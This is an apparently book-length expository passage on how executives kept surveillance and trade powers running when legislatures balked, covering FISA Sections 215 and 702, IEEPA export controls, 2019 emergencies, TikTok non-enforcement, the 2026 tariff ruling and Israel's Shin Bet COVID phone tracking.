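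Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the main surveillance law passed after the 2001 attacks, let the FBI obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. In May 2006 the FISA court accepted the government's argument that the records of nearly all American phone calls were relevant, because investigators could find terrorists' contacts only by searching the whole set. The court's orders were still secret when Congress renewed Section 215 in 2010 and 2011.

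Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed the program in June 2013. A federal appeals court in New York ruled on May 7, 2015 that Section 215 did not authorize it. The government argued that Congress had accepted its interpretation of the law by renewing it. The court held that Congress could not have ratified a program that many members did not know about.

Section 215 of the Patriot Act was due to expire on June 1, 2015. The House had passed a replacement, the USA Freedom Act, by 338 votes to 88. In the Senate, Majority Leader Mitch McConnell wanted to renew the existing law unchanged. On May 23 the Freedom Act fell three votes short of the 60 it needed, and a two-month extension failed too. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky then blocked further short extensions, and Section 215 lapsed.

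President Barack Obama supported the replacement bill and did not look for a way around the lapse. The NSA stopped collecting phone records in bulk. On June 2 the Senate passed the USA Freedom Act by 67 votes to 32, and Obama signed it that night. Under the act, phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA would need a court order based on a specific phone number or similar term to get them. Because the act allowed a 180-day transition, the FISA court let bulk collection resume until the end of November.

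The sunset gave the program's opponents most of their leverage, because McConnell's side could block the House bill but could not extend the existing power without passing legislation.

The replacement lasted less than four years. The NSA found that phone companies had sent it records it had no authority to receive, deleted three years' worth of records in 2018, and shut the system down in early 2019. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported in February 2020 that the system had cost about $100 million and given the FBI unique information only twice.

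### The 2020 lapse and Executive Order 12333

Section 215 expired again on March 15, 2020, together with two narrower FISA powers. The House had passed a renewal, and in May the Senate passed an amended version by 80 votes to 16. But President Trump threatened to veto the bill, the House dropped its planned vote, and the two chambers never agreed on a text.

An exception Congress had written years earlier softened the effect by letting the FBI keep using the expired powers for any investigation that began before the deadline or concerned events before it. The FBI also fell back on an older law that covered fewer kinds of records, including those of hotels and car rental companies.

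Senator Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Intelligence Committee, warned the Senate that if Congress did not renew the surveillance powers, the president could do the same things without its permission under Executive Order 12333. Ronald Reagan issued that order in 1981 to set ground rules for intelligence agencies. It has no expiry date, and collection under it needs no approval from the FISA court. In July 2020, Senators Patrick Leahy, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, wrote to the administration to ask whether it was relying on any such claim. No public evidence has shown that it was.

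Burr was right about some kinds of surveillance. FISA mostly does not cover the interception of foreigners' messages outside the United States, which can also pick up Americans' messages. *The Washington Post* reported in 2013 that the NSA and its British counterpart had tapped the cables linking Google's and Yahoo's data centers abroad. Both companies responded by encrypting that traffic.

An executive order could not replace Section 215. It binds federal agencies but does not give them the power to make a phone company hand over its customers' records. An agency would have to persuade the company to share them, and another federal law restricts what phone companies may share voluntarily.

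Buying data is the more practical fallback because it needs only money that Congress has already provided, and a lapse in Section 215 does not prevent it. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Senator Ron Wyden in January 2021 that it bought phone location data from commercial brokers and did not think it needed a warrant.

### Section 702 and the votes of 2026

Section 702 lets the NSA and other agencies obtain the calls, emails and other messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. Each year the attorney general and the director of national intelligence certify the procedures for choosing targets and handling the data. If the FISA court approves, the agencies pick the targets themselves and send the companies orders, called directives. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), which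 draws on official statistics.

Americans' messages to and from those targets end up in the same databases, and FBI agents can search for them without a warrant. The number of such searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, the year Congress tightened the rules, and rose to 7,413 in 2025. Critics want a judge to approve each search. Supporters reply that the program is too valuable to put at risk. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*).

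The 2024 law extended Section 702 to April 20, 2026. Trump demanded another 18 months, but the House rejected both that proposal and a five-year renewal in mid-April. Congress instead extended the program to April 30, New Hampshire Public Radio (2026) reported. On April 29 the House voted 235–191 for a three-year renewal that increased criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to give written statements about its searches for Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026).

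The Senate passed another short extension instead of taking up that bill, and the House agreed by 261 votes to 111 (The Washington Times, 2026). According to the text in the Congressional Record, the extension moved the expiration date from April 30 to June 12, 2026, without changing the program's rules.

By early June the Senate Intelligence Committee's leaders, Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Mark Warner, had a deal for a three-year FISA renewal. On June 2, Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had no intelligence experience and had referred some of Trump's opponents to the Justice Department over their mortgages. Democrats abandoned the deal. On June 5 the Senate voted 47–52 against taking up a long-term renewal, with seven Republicans joining most Democrats, according to Roll Call's *FISA reauthorization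 stalls in early-morning Senate vote* (2026).

On June 11 both chambers tried to extend Section 702 to July 2. Democrats blocked the extension in the Senate. The House rejected it 198–218, short of the two thirds required under the fast procedure Republican leaders had chosen (Washington Examiner, *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse*, 2026). The law expired the next day.

Many of the members who let the law expire supported the program but objected to the person who would control it. Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called the prospect of Pulte running it "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old boy", according to The Washington Times. The House had approved a renewal six weeks before the lapse, and Cotton and Grassley (2026) believed the June compromise would have won nearly 70 votes in the Senate.

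### Why collection continued

Cotton and Senate Judiciary Committee Chairman Chuck Grassley had asked the White House on June 5 to prepare an executive order "if necessary" to fill the gap. Trump said on June 11 that he might issue one. By the next day an administration official had ruled it out, telling The Washington Times that an order could not create new certifications or compel private companies to hand over data. Companies that cooperated anyway would also lose their legal immunity. Tech Policy Press' *Stop the FISA fearmongering and allow fair votes on reforms* had argued that coercing companies this way would be unconstitutional.

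Congress had already provided for a lapse, so the executive did not need the order. The 2008 act's transition rules keep any order, authorization or directive issued under Section 702 in force until its own expiry date. The FISA court had reportedly approved a new one-year certification in March, before the original deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) therefore concluded that agencies could keep collecting under it. The court keeps its oversight role, companies keep their protection from lawsuits, and the government can ask the court to hold a company in contempt for refusing to comply.

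Members of Congress disagreed about how solid this theory was. Himes said no court had tested it. Warner said companies had told Congress in 2024 that a certification alone would not be enough for them, and some had begun refusing orders that spring when the law nearly expired. Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, told Fortune (2026) that the country was "rolling the dice with national security".

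The nearest precedent favors the government. The Protect America Act expired in February 2008, almost five months before Congress passed its successor, while Yahoo was fighting a directive issued under the expired act. The FISA court ruled that the directive was still binding and ordered Yahoo to comply. Yahoo later disclosed that the government had threatened to fine it $250,000 a day. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants tighter limits on Section 702, noted that Congress strengthened the transition rules after that case. Himes was right that no court had ruled on the current wording, but the FISA court had already enforced a weaker version.

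Warner came around to this view. According to Fox News' *SEE IT*, he argued after the expiry that "there has not been a lapse", because companies still had to turn over data.

The Brennan Center dates the court's approval of the certification to March 17, 2026, so collection can run until March 17, 2027, eleven months past the deadline Congress set in 2024. Letting collection continue until the certification expires is sensible because it keeps a Senate scheduling problem from cutting off a wiretap on a terrorist. But it also means that a sunset on Section 702 ends the program only after a delay, which the executive can lengthen by renewing its certification shortly before the law expires.

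### The renewal fight after the midterms

The Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and the next Congress is likely to be friendlier to a warrant rule. Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, wants to renew Section 702 before then. He predicted that a renewal in early 2027 would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Members would then have to vote against the whole defense bill to stop the renewal.

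Demand Progress, an advocacy group, and 26 other organizations asked congressional leaders on November 12 to keep the renewal out of the defense bill (*Privacy Advocates to Congress*, 2026). Before the power expired, Guariglia, a policy analyst at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had taken a harder line in *The 702 Ultimatum* (2026), arguing that Congress should let it lapse unless lawmakers added a warrant requirement. Wyden, still the program's most persistent critic in the Senate, told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

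House and Senate negotiators had not decided by November 18 whether the defense bill would renew Section 702. In early December the law was still expired and collection was continuing. If Congress passes nothing by March 17, 2027, the agencies will have to seek individual FISA court orders for most of the surveillance they now conduct under it. Each order requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, which the agencies could not show for 350,000 people.

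That deadline also limits what Trump can do with a veto. If the new Congress sends him a renewal with a warrant rule, vetoing it would mean letting the program end.

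## Export controls, arms sales, the border wall and TikTok: presidents against Congress, 1994 to 2026

When Section 702 expired in June 2026, the White House ruled out replacing it by executive order, because an order alone cannot make a company hand over data. Bill Clinton faced a similar problem in August 1994, when the law behind US export controls was about to expire. He could keep the controls in force by executive order because an emergency statute already gave presidents power over private trade with foreigners. That statute was the legal basis for the controls for most of the next 24 years.

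### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) in 1977, a year after the National Emergencies Act. Presidents had been using the Trading with the Enemy Act, a First World War law, to handle peacetime economic problems, and Congress wanted a narrower law for that purpose.

To use IEEPA, the president must declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least in large part from abroad. The president can then block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest. Most American sanctions rest on this power, as Casey and Rennack (2024) explain in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*. Of the 40 national emergencies in force in April 2022, 37 cited IEEPA (Casey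 and Wilhelm 2022).

### Export controls on emergency power, 1994 to 2018

Export controls require companies to get a license before they send certain goods or technology abroad. The Commerce Department runs the controls on products with both civilian and military uses, such as lasers, machine tools and computers. Its authority came from the Export Administration Act of 1979, which had an expiry date.

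Congress let the Export Administration Act lapse several times. Ronald Reagan covered gaps in 1983 and 1984 by declaring emergencies under IEEPA, and George H. W. Bush declared another on September 30, 1990, according to Clinton's *Message to the Congress Reporting on the Continuation of Export Control Regulations* (1994). Congress later revived the act, but it expired again on June 30, 1994. Clinton declared an emergency that day and wrote in *Executive Order 12923* (1994) that he intended to end it once Congress renewed the law.

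Congress renewed the act on July 5, but only until August 20. On August 19 Clinton declared another emergency, which he extended each year by notice, as described in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on Continuation of the National Emergency* (1996). According to the Commerce Department's *Principal Statutory Authority for the Export Administration Regulations* (2001), Congress revived the act on November 13, 2000, and it lapsed again on August 20, 2001. George W. Bush had declared an emergency three days before it lapsed, and he and his successors renewed that emergency every year. Between August 1994 and August 2018, the act was in force for about nine months.

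The legal theory was a stretch, because IEEPA requires a threat from abroad and these emergencies arose because Congress missed its own deadline, on a date everyone knew in advance. To meet the requirement, the orders described the threat as foreigners' unrestricted access to American goods and technology. Companies and individuals occasionally challenged the arrangement in court, without success.

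Congress had never refused the power, which helped the government. Members who put military security first and members who spoke for exporters could not agree on a new law, though few of them wanted the controls to end. Clinton told Congress in August 1994 that neither branch had allowed controls to lapse since 1949 (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1994). Senator Mike Enzi, a Wyoming Republican, introduced a replacement bill in January 2001, which the Congressional Research Service described in *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* (2002). The Senate passed it 85–14 on September 6, but the House never passed it.

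The emergency probably prolonged this deadlock. If the controls had really been about to end in 1994, both camps would have had a strong reason to settle. Because the controls continued, each camp could wait for better terms.

The executive also changed the old rules. In November 1996 Clinton moved most commercial encryption products from the State Department's list of munitions to the Commerce Department's list. Programmers then needed a license to post strong encryption code online, under regulations that rested on a declared emergency.

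IEEPA did not fully replace the expired act, because Clinton's order kept the old system only where it did not conflict with IEEPA's limits, including its lower penalties. For years IEEPA capped criminal fines at $50,000, while the expired act had allowed fines on companies of up to $1 million or five times the value of the exports, whichever was greater. Congress did not raise IEEPA's penalties to a comparable level until 2007.

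Worry about Chinese companies acquiring American technology eventually ended the deadlock. Trump signed the Export Control Reform Act on August 13, 2018, as part of the annual defense authorization law. The act required the government to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that needed controls, and it has no expiration date. It is now the legal basis for the regulations that let the Commerce Department require a license to export an AI model.

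Before 2018, export controls were supposed to end unless Congress acted, and presidents used emergency power to continue them. Congress then removed the deadline, so most controls no longer depend on emergency power. They continue unless Congress repeals them, and a president who supports them can veto the repeal. The 2001 emergency remained in effect because IEEPA still supports some controls related to weapons of mass destruction, as Casey and Wilhelm noted.

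### The border wall

The Export Administration Act lapsed because Congress could not agree on a new law. In 2019, majorities in both chambers agreed that a president was misusing emergency powers but could not stop him.

Trump had demanded $5.7 billion for a wall on the Mexican border, a barrier of steel posts with lights, cameras and sensors. After a 35-day government shutdown, Congress provided $1.375 billion. Trump signed the spending law on February 15, 2019, and declared a national emergency the same day.

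The declaration triggered a law that lets the Pentagon pay for military construction Congress has not approved with money meant for other construction projects. The administration took $3.6 billion this way. It took about $3.1 billion more from Treasury and Pentagon accounts that it could use without an emergency, so a vote to end the emergency could not have stopped all the extra spending.

Trump pointed out that earlier presidents had used emergency authority to spend money. George H. W. Bush had done so after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, and George W. Bush after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But neither had asked Congress for the money shortly before and failed to get it. Roll Call (2020) found that the 13 House Republicans who first voted to end Trump's border emergency were mostly defending Congress's power and did not necessarily oppose a wall.

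In March and September the U.S. Congress passed the two resolutions that Trump vetoed, both with some Republican votes. Fourteen Republicans joined the Democrats in the first override attempt, according to MPR News' *Trump's national emergency stands as House fails to override veto* (2019). Before the September vote, the Pentagon published a list of the projects that would lose money, so senators could see what the wall would cost their own states. Even so, the number of Republican senators voting against the emergency barely changed, from 12 in March to 11 in September, according to The Texas Tribune (2019).

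President Joe Biden ended the emergency on January 20, 2021, his first day in office. Trump declared a new border emergency on January 20, 2025.

### Precision weapons for the Gulf

The other emergency of 2019, over arms sales, involved a much shorter procedure. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the executive must notify Congress of large arms sales and then wait, usually for 30 days. In practice it also consults the leaders of the two foreign affairs committees first, and any of them can place an informal hold on a sale. Senator Bob Menendez, the top Democrat on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had been holding up precision-guided bombs for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2018 because their air war in Yemen was killing civilians.

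On May 24, 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo cited a growing threat from Iran and told Congress that an emergency required immediate arms sales. His declaration waived the waiting period for 22 agreements worth more than $8 billion with Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Vetoes Challenge to Arab Arms Sales*. The administration did not need the National Emergencies Act, so the president had no emergency to renew each year.

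The Senate voted to block all 22 agreements. The House took up three of the most disputed, which covered precision-guided weapons for both countries and joint production of the weapons in Saudi Arabia. Ballotpedia's *President Trump vetoes three resolutions related to arms sales* identified the weapons as Paveway laser-guided bombs. Joint production is harder to reverse than a sale because it also transfers some of the ability to make the weapon.

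Trump vetoed the resolutions on July 24. In a message printed in the Congressional Record (2019), he wrote that "ill-conceived and time-consuming resolutions" would not end the war in Yemen.

| 2019 measure | House passage | Senate passage | Veto | Override attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First border resolution | 245–182, February 26 | 59–41, March 14 | March 15 | House, 248–181, March 26 |
| Second border resolution | 236–174, September 27 | 54–41, September 25 | October 15 | Senate, 53–36, October 17 |
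| Three arms sale resolutions | 238–190 twice and 237–190, July 17 | 53–45 twice and 51–45, June 20 | July 24 | Senate, 45–40, 45–39 and 46–41, July 29 |

None of the override votes came close to the required two thirds. The Week's *Senate fails to override Trump vetoes on 3 Saudi arms sales bans* reported that seven Democrats, six of them running for president, missed the arms sale votes. Their votes would not have changed the result.

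The State Department's inspector general reported in August 2020 that Pompeo had followed the legal procedure, which was not hard to do because the statute does not define an emergency. The inspector general also found that the department had not fully assessed the risk to civilians.

Defense News' *US Senate allows arms sales to Saudi Arabia, sustaining Trump vetoes* reported worries that a later administration might bypass Congress in the same way. Two have since used the emergency provision to send weapons to Israel. Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, used it in December 2023 for tank ammunition, and Marco Rubio used it in March 2025 for about $4 billion in weapons. Biden stopped sales of offensive weapons to Saudi Arabia in 2021 and allowed them again in 2024, and Congress did not force either decision.

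### TikTok and non-enforcement

In April 2024, Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business by January 19, 2025. Members feared that China's government could use the app to collect data on Americans or shape what they saw. The act passed as part of a foreign aid package by veto-proof majorities, 360–58 in the House and 79–18 in the Senate, and Biden signed it on April 24.

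The penalties applied mainly to companies other than TikTok. App stores that carried the app after the deadline, and hosting firms that kept it running, could owe up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the maximum was $850 billion.

TikTok sued, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the law 3–0 in December 2024. A week later, the leaders of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to TikTok, Apple and Google (2024). The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, with no dissents. The justices accepted that the government had good reason to keep a foreign adversary from gathering data on so many Americans.

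TikTok went dark late on January 18. It came back the next day after President-elect Trump promised to delay the ban. On January 20 he ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google still kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, and Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban* linked the wait to reported worries about liability.

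Their caution made sense because an order not to enforce a law does not repeal it, and the government generally has five years to sue for a civil penalty. A president who took office in 2029 could have sued them over violations in January 2025. The Justice Department had sent Google an assurance on January 30, and Google wrote back about it on February 10. In its reply to Google, included in the released file *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act*, the department promised to give up its claims irrevocably.

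Trump extended the delay on April 4, and Attorney General Pam Bondi sent letters to companies the next day. The Department of Justice's *Enforcement of the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2025) contains her letters to Apple, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, T-Mobile and several firms that host or deliver internet traffic. Bondi told each company that it had "committed no violation of the Act". In the letters to Apple and Google, she also permanently waived any past claims. The letters to Amazon and Microsoft had no such waiver, which left them less protected from a later attorney general.

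Bondi mainly argued that a sudden shutdown would interfere with the president's constitutional duties in national security and foreign affairs, and that the act was "properly read" not to infringe on them. This went well beyond giving enforcement a low priority, because on her reading the companies were not breaking the law at all, although the law named TikTok and the Supreme Court had just upheld it. A critique in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the letters' central claims "astonishing in their breadth". The letters became public in July 2025 through a records request (Rozenshtein, 2025).

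There is a reasonable case for some delay, since Congress wanted a sale more than a shutdown and a sale takes time. The act allowed for this by letting the president grant one extension of up to 90 days if he certified to Congress that a buyer had made real progress and had binding agreements in place. Trump never made that certification. By July 2025 he had delayed enforcement three times, according to AppleInsider, and he issued two more orders in September.

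Trump's delays in enforcing the act were hard to stop. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and Bondi told the companies that the Justice Department would go to court to protect that exclusive role. Most people with a direct financial stake were glad to have TikTok back. One exception was Tony Tan, a Google shareholder who published the letters and went to court, according to 9to5Mac's *This is the letter Donald Trump sent Apple to keep TikTok*. No court ruled on the delays before a sale made them moot.

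Congress was in no better position. Members can vote on a resolution to end a declared emergency, but here no emergency had been declared, and a second law would have depended on the same attorney general to enforce it.

In September 2025 Trump approved a plan to move TikTok's American business into a new company, and the deal closed on January 22, 2026, a year and three days after the deadline. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, each took 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent that counts as foreign control under the act.

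So the ban did force a sale, on the president's schedule. It is less clear that the sale met Congress's terms. The act rules out any continuing cooperation with ByteDance on the algorithm that chooses which videos people see, but the new company licenses that algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. The act lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided that this one did.

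### The 2026 tariff ruling

Tariffs made emergency power much easier to challenge in court, because importers had to pay them and could sue. In early 2025, Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and used IEEPA to impose tariffs on nearly every country. No president had imposed tariffs under the law in its 48 years. Small businesses and 12 states sued and won, but the judges let the government keep collecting the tariffs while it appealed, so they remained in place for about a year.

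On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The government had conceded that presidents have no inherent power to impose them in peacetime, so its case depended on two words in the statute, "regulate" and "importation". Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax, and that the government could not name any other statute where it did. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued in dissent that tariffs are an ordinary way to regulate imports and that lawmakers in 1977 would have understood them that way.

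The majority split over the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive claims a power of great economic or political importance. Roberts and two other justices relied on the doctrine and saw no exception for emergency statutes. Roberts repeated Jackson's warning from the steel seizure case that emergency powers tend to create emergencies, and he noted that, on the government's view, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the president. Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough. The three dissenters thought the doctrine should not apply to a foreign affairs law like IEEPA. Because only three justices supported the passages on emergencies, those passages do not bind lower courts.

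That matters for technology because most of what presidents do to technology under IEEPA is not a tax. The Court declined to define the rest of the president's power over imports, and it described blocking goods and prohibiting transactions as normal uses of the law. A president can apparently still ban a foreign product under IEEPA, but cannot impose a tariff on it. The ruling does not threaten export controls, most of which have been authorized by a separate statute since 2018.

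The ruling will also carry less weight where presidents have some constitutional authority of their own. A Lawfare analysis contrasted the power to impose tariffs, which belongs to Congress alone, with decisions such as where to deploy troops. Government lawyers defending surveillance or arms sales would draw the same contrast.

The Court also did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were really emergencies, and the declarations could stand without the tariffs. After the ruling, Trump dropped tariffs on countries that supply oil to Cuba but kept the Cuba emergency, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. He also kept using IEEPA to suspend the duty-free exemption for packages worth up to $800.

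Trump then turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows import surcharges of up to 15 percent to deal with balance-of-payments deficits. His own lawyers had told an appeals court that this law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out in *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2026). But unlike Trump's reading of IEEPA, Section 122 caps the rate and ends the surcharge after 150 days unless Congress votes to extend it.

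## Phone tracking in Israel and biometric identity in India, 2009 to 2021

Cabinets in Israel and India ran technologies that their parliaments had not approved. Israel's tracked phones to find people exposed to COVID-19, and India's collected the fingerprints and iris scans of more than a billion people. An American president can face a hostile majority for years because voters elect Congress separately. Such standoffs should be rare in parliamentary systems, where a cabinet stays in office only while the legislature tolerates it, but both of these cabinets were weak in the chamber or committee whose consent they needed.

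### The Shin Bet's database

For nearly two decades, the Israel Security Agency, the domestic security service usually called the Shin Bet, gathered records from every licensed phone and internet company into a secret database known as the Tool. The records are metadata, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not the content. *Who Will Watch the Watchmen?* (Cahane 2020) explains that the prime minister decides which data the companies must hand over, and that the agency can search the data without a court order. Most Israelis learned of the Tool only when a newspaper exposed it in 2020.

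A 2002 statute lists the agency's purposes, and public health is not among them. The cabinet can assign the agency other work to protect "essential national security interests", but only with the consent of a subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament.

On March 9, 2020, the Health Ministry emailed the Shin Bet about a patient whose source of infection was unknown. The agency's lawyer approved a search, and the agency reconstructed the patient's movements. Three days later, it agreed to trace a second patient. In *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, Cahane (2021) reads a later audit as finding that these first searches had no legal basis. The auditor, the State Comptroller of Israel (2020), wrote more mildly that the agency needed explicit authorization to remove any doubt about its power to share the information.

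### Emergency regulations in March 2020

The cabinet voted for that authorization on March 15 and sent it to the subcommittee the next day. Israel had just held its third deadlocked election in a year, and the subcommittee met hours before the new Knesset took office and the old committees dissolved. According to Lawfare, the subcommittee's legal advisers had many comments on the draft, and the members ran out of time. *Israeli Government Bypasses Parliament, Approves Surveillance on Civilians to Fight Covid-19* (Kabir, 2020) called this a refusal, but it was closer to an insistence on a proper debate, which there was no time left to hold.

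That night the cabinet issued emergency regulations instead. Israel's Basic Law on the government, which has constitutional rank, allows this whenever a state of emergency is in force, and one has been in force since 1948. The regulations can override ordinary statutes, but they expire after three months unless the Knesset extends them.

The regulations let the Shin Bet trace patients and their contacts for 14 days. The Times of Israel reported that the cabinet had dropped many of the restrictions that ministers and the agency had promised. Parallel regulations let the police use phone locations to check that people stayed in quarantine.

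Several groups sued the government. On March 19 Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, ruled that the Shin Bet would have to stop its phone tracking unless the Knesset set up its oversight committees by noon on March 24. Until then the agency could trace only patients with a positive laboratory test. The cabinet now needed a working legislature to keep its program running. The Knesset formed the committees on the day of the deadline.

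The reconstituted subcommittee debated the tracking five times, three in public, and amended the text. On March 31 it approved a cabinet decision that replaced the regulations and ran until April 30. The agency now had to report its numbers to the subcommittee every six days. Health officials told the members they could not say how long they would need the tracking, and that easing the lockdown would make it more necessary.

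The regulations that let Israeli police track phones to enforce coronavirus quarantine were due to expire in April. The Knesset's Foreign Affairs and Defense Committee voted to block a bill extending them, according to The Algemeiner's *Israel Suspends Cellphone-Tracking for Coronavirus Quarantine Enforcement*. The government dropped the bill, and police tracking ended.

### Ben Meir v. Prime Minister

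The High Court decided the main case on April 26, 2020. The petitioners included the lawyer Shachar Ben Meir, two civil rights groups and the journalists' union. They argued that the 2002 statute allowed the Shin Bet to work only on security in the ordinary sense. The government pointed out that the statute uses "state security" in one place and "national security" in another, and read the second phrase as broader.

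In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister* (2020), Israel's High Court of Justice accepted the government's reading on the condition that the cabinet use the clause outside the security field only against a severe and imminent danger to the country's people or its system of government. The court found that the epidemic had met that test in March.

The harder issue was whether a vague clause and a subcommittee's consent were enough to authorize such intrusive tracking. Israeli courts expect the full legislature to settle the basic terms of important policies, a rule somewhat like the American major questions doctrine. Chief Justice Esther Hayut reasoned that the authorization can be less explicit in an emergency, because the executive cannot wait for a statute, but that this excuse weakens over time. The court therefore held that the March decision was lawful but that tracking after April 30 would require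 a temporary statute. It allowed an extension of a few weeks if the government began to legislate. It also ruled, by two votes to one, that the agency could not trace journalists without their consent.

In Justice Jackson's scheme, legislative silence can help the executive. Under *Ben Meir*, each month without a statute makes the executive's position worse.

The cabinet asked for an extension to mid-June, and the subcommittee gave it three weeks, to May 26. In late May the cabinet limited the tracking to cases that human investigators could not resolve, reportedly at the Shin Bet's suggestion. The cabinet drafted a bill but decided not to introduce it, and the first round of tracking ended on June 8. According to Cahane, the agency's director reportedly asked for that too. Infections were low, and the agency worried about exposing its methods.

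Infections rose again within weeks. The Knesset passed a three-week statute on July 1 and, later that month, a longer one valid until January 2021. The longer law allowed the cabinet to authorize tracking for up to 21 days at a time if it found no suitable alternative. A Knesset committee could shorten or refuse each authorization, and the Health Ministry could use the agency only when daily cases exceeded 200.

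### How well the tracking worked

The Health Ministry sent the Shin Bet each patient's name, identity number, phone number and date of diagnosis. The agency worked out where the patient had been over the previous 14 days and tried to identify anyone who had spent 15 minutes within two meters of them. The ministry then texted the people identified an order to quarantine.

The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* covers both rounds of tracking up to August 3, 2020. By then the ministry had sent details of 62,219 patients, and the agency had checked the contacts of 43,250. It found 499,577 contacts, of whom 17,719 later tested positive. Those 17,719 equal 28.5 percent of the patients whose details the ministry had sent, the figure that makes the tracking look most useful.

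The share of contacts who turned out to be infected makes it look much worse, especially beside the results of ordinary interviews with patients.

| Summer 2020 | Phone tracking, July 1 to August 3 | Interviews, July 1 to August 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts found | 349,985 | 172,261 |
| Contacts who tested positive | 13,275 | 41,220 |
| Share who tested positive | 3.8% | 23.9% |
| Average contacts per patient | 11.2 | 4.2 |

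The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Shin Bet because the agency left out patients' close relatives, the people most likely to catch the virus. The agency told the auditors that its rate had improved to 4.6 percent, or 7.3 percent by the Health Ministry's method, which adjusted for relatives and duplicates. The comptroller replied that the missing relatives explained only part of the gap.

The audit does not count how many people the tracking wrongly sent into quarantine. The 481,858 contacts left after subtracting the positive cases are a poor estimate, because the total includes some people more than once and the rules required quarantine for a person who sat next to a patient, even if that person was not infected.

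Appeals are a better guide to the tracking's accuracy, though only some people appealed. Shin Bet officials estimated that the ministry granted about half of the appeals it answered. *Phone tracing of corona patients more effective that traditional contact tracing* (Shoval and Yasur Beit-Or, 2020) put the share at 62 percent for July and August. Most people who won their appeals had only declared that they kept their distance, so a granted appeal does not prove that the location was wrong. But the comptroller found that the agency's tools could not locate people with the precision the ministry needed, and that healthy people who had never been close to a patient went into quarantine as a result.

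Interviewers would have found many of the infected contacts without phone tracking. By December 2020, the Intelligence Ministry credited surveillance alone with 7 percent of detected cases, the Thomson Reuters Foundation (2021) reported. The State Comptroller of Israel (2021) found that interviews and tracking together had flagged, before diagnosis, 48 percent of the 598,207 cases confirmed up to late January 2021.

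The comptroller also found four breaches of the privacy rules. In one, Shin Bet researchers analyzed anonymous data on people who were neither patients nor contacts, because those people had been in an area with many infections. In another, an automatic backup preserved files that the agency was supposed to delete. The agency reported both breaches to the attorney general's office.

### The 2021 ruling and the Omicron regulations

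Opponents of the tracking returned to court. The Association for Civil Rights in Israel argued that the tracking found only a fifth of carriers and put nearly 600,000 people in quarantine (ACRI, 2021). On March 1, 2021, a majority of a seven-judge panel left the statute in force but restricted its use. From March 14 the government could track only patients who refused to cooperate with investigators or could not remember whom they had met, and it had to publish clear criteria.

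Justice Isaac Amit wrote that Israel was "the only Western democracy that enlisted its clandestine spy agency" against the virus, according to Michigan Public (2021). The deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, called the court's ruling a crime against Israelis' health. The Knesset had extended the law past January but let it expire in July.

The Omicron variant appeared four months later. The cabinet, now led by Naftali Bennett, immediately returned to emergency regulations, although *Ben Meir* had required a statute for long-term tracking. The new regulations were much narrower than those of 2020. They lasted five days and covered only confirmed or suspected Omicron carriers, with seven days of location history. They dropped the 200-case threshold because the government wanted to use the Tool to catch the first few cases. Officials called the regulations a "bridge loan" until the Knesset could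 pass a law.

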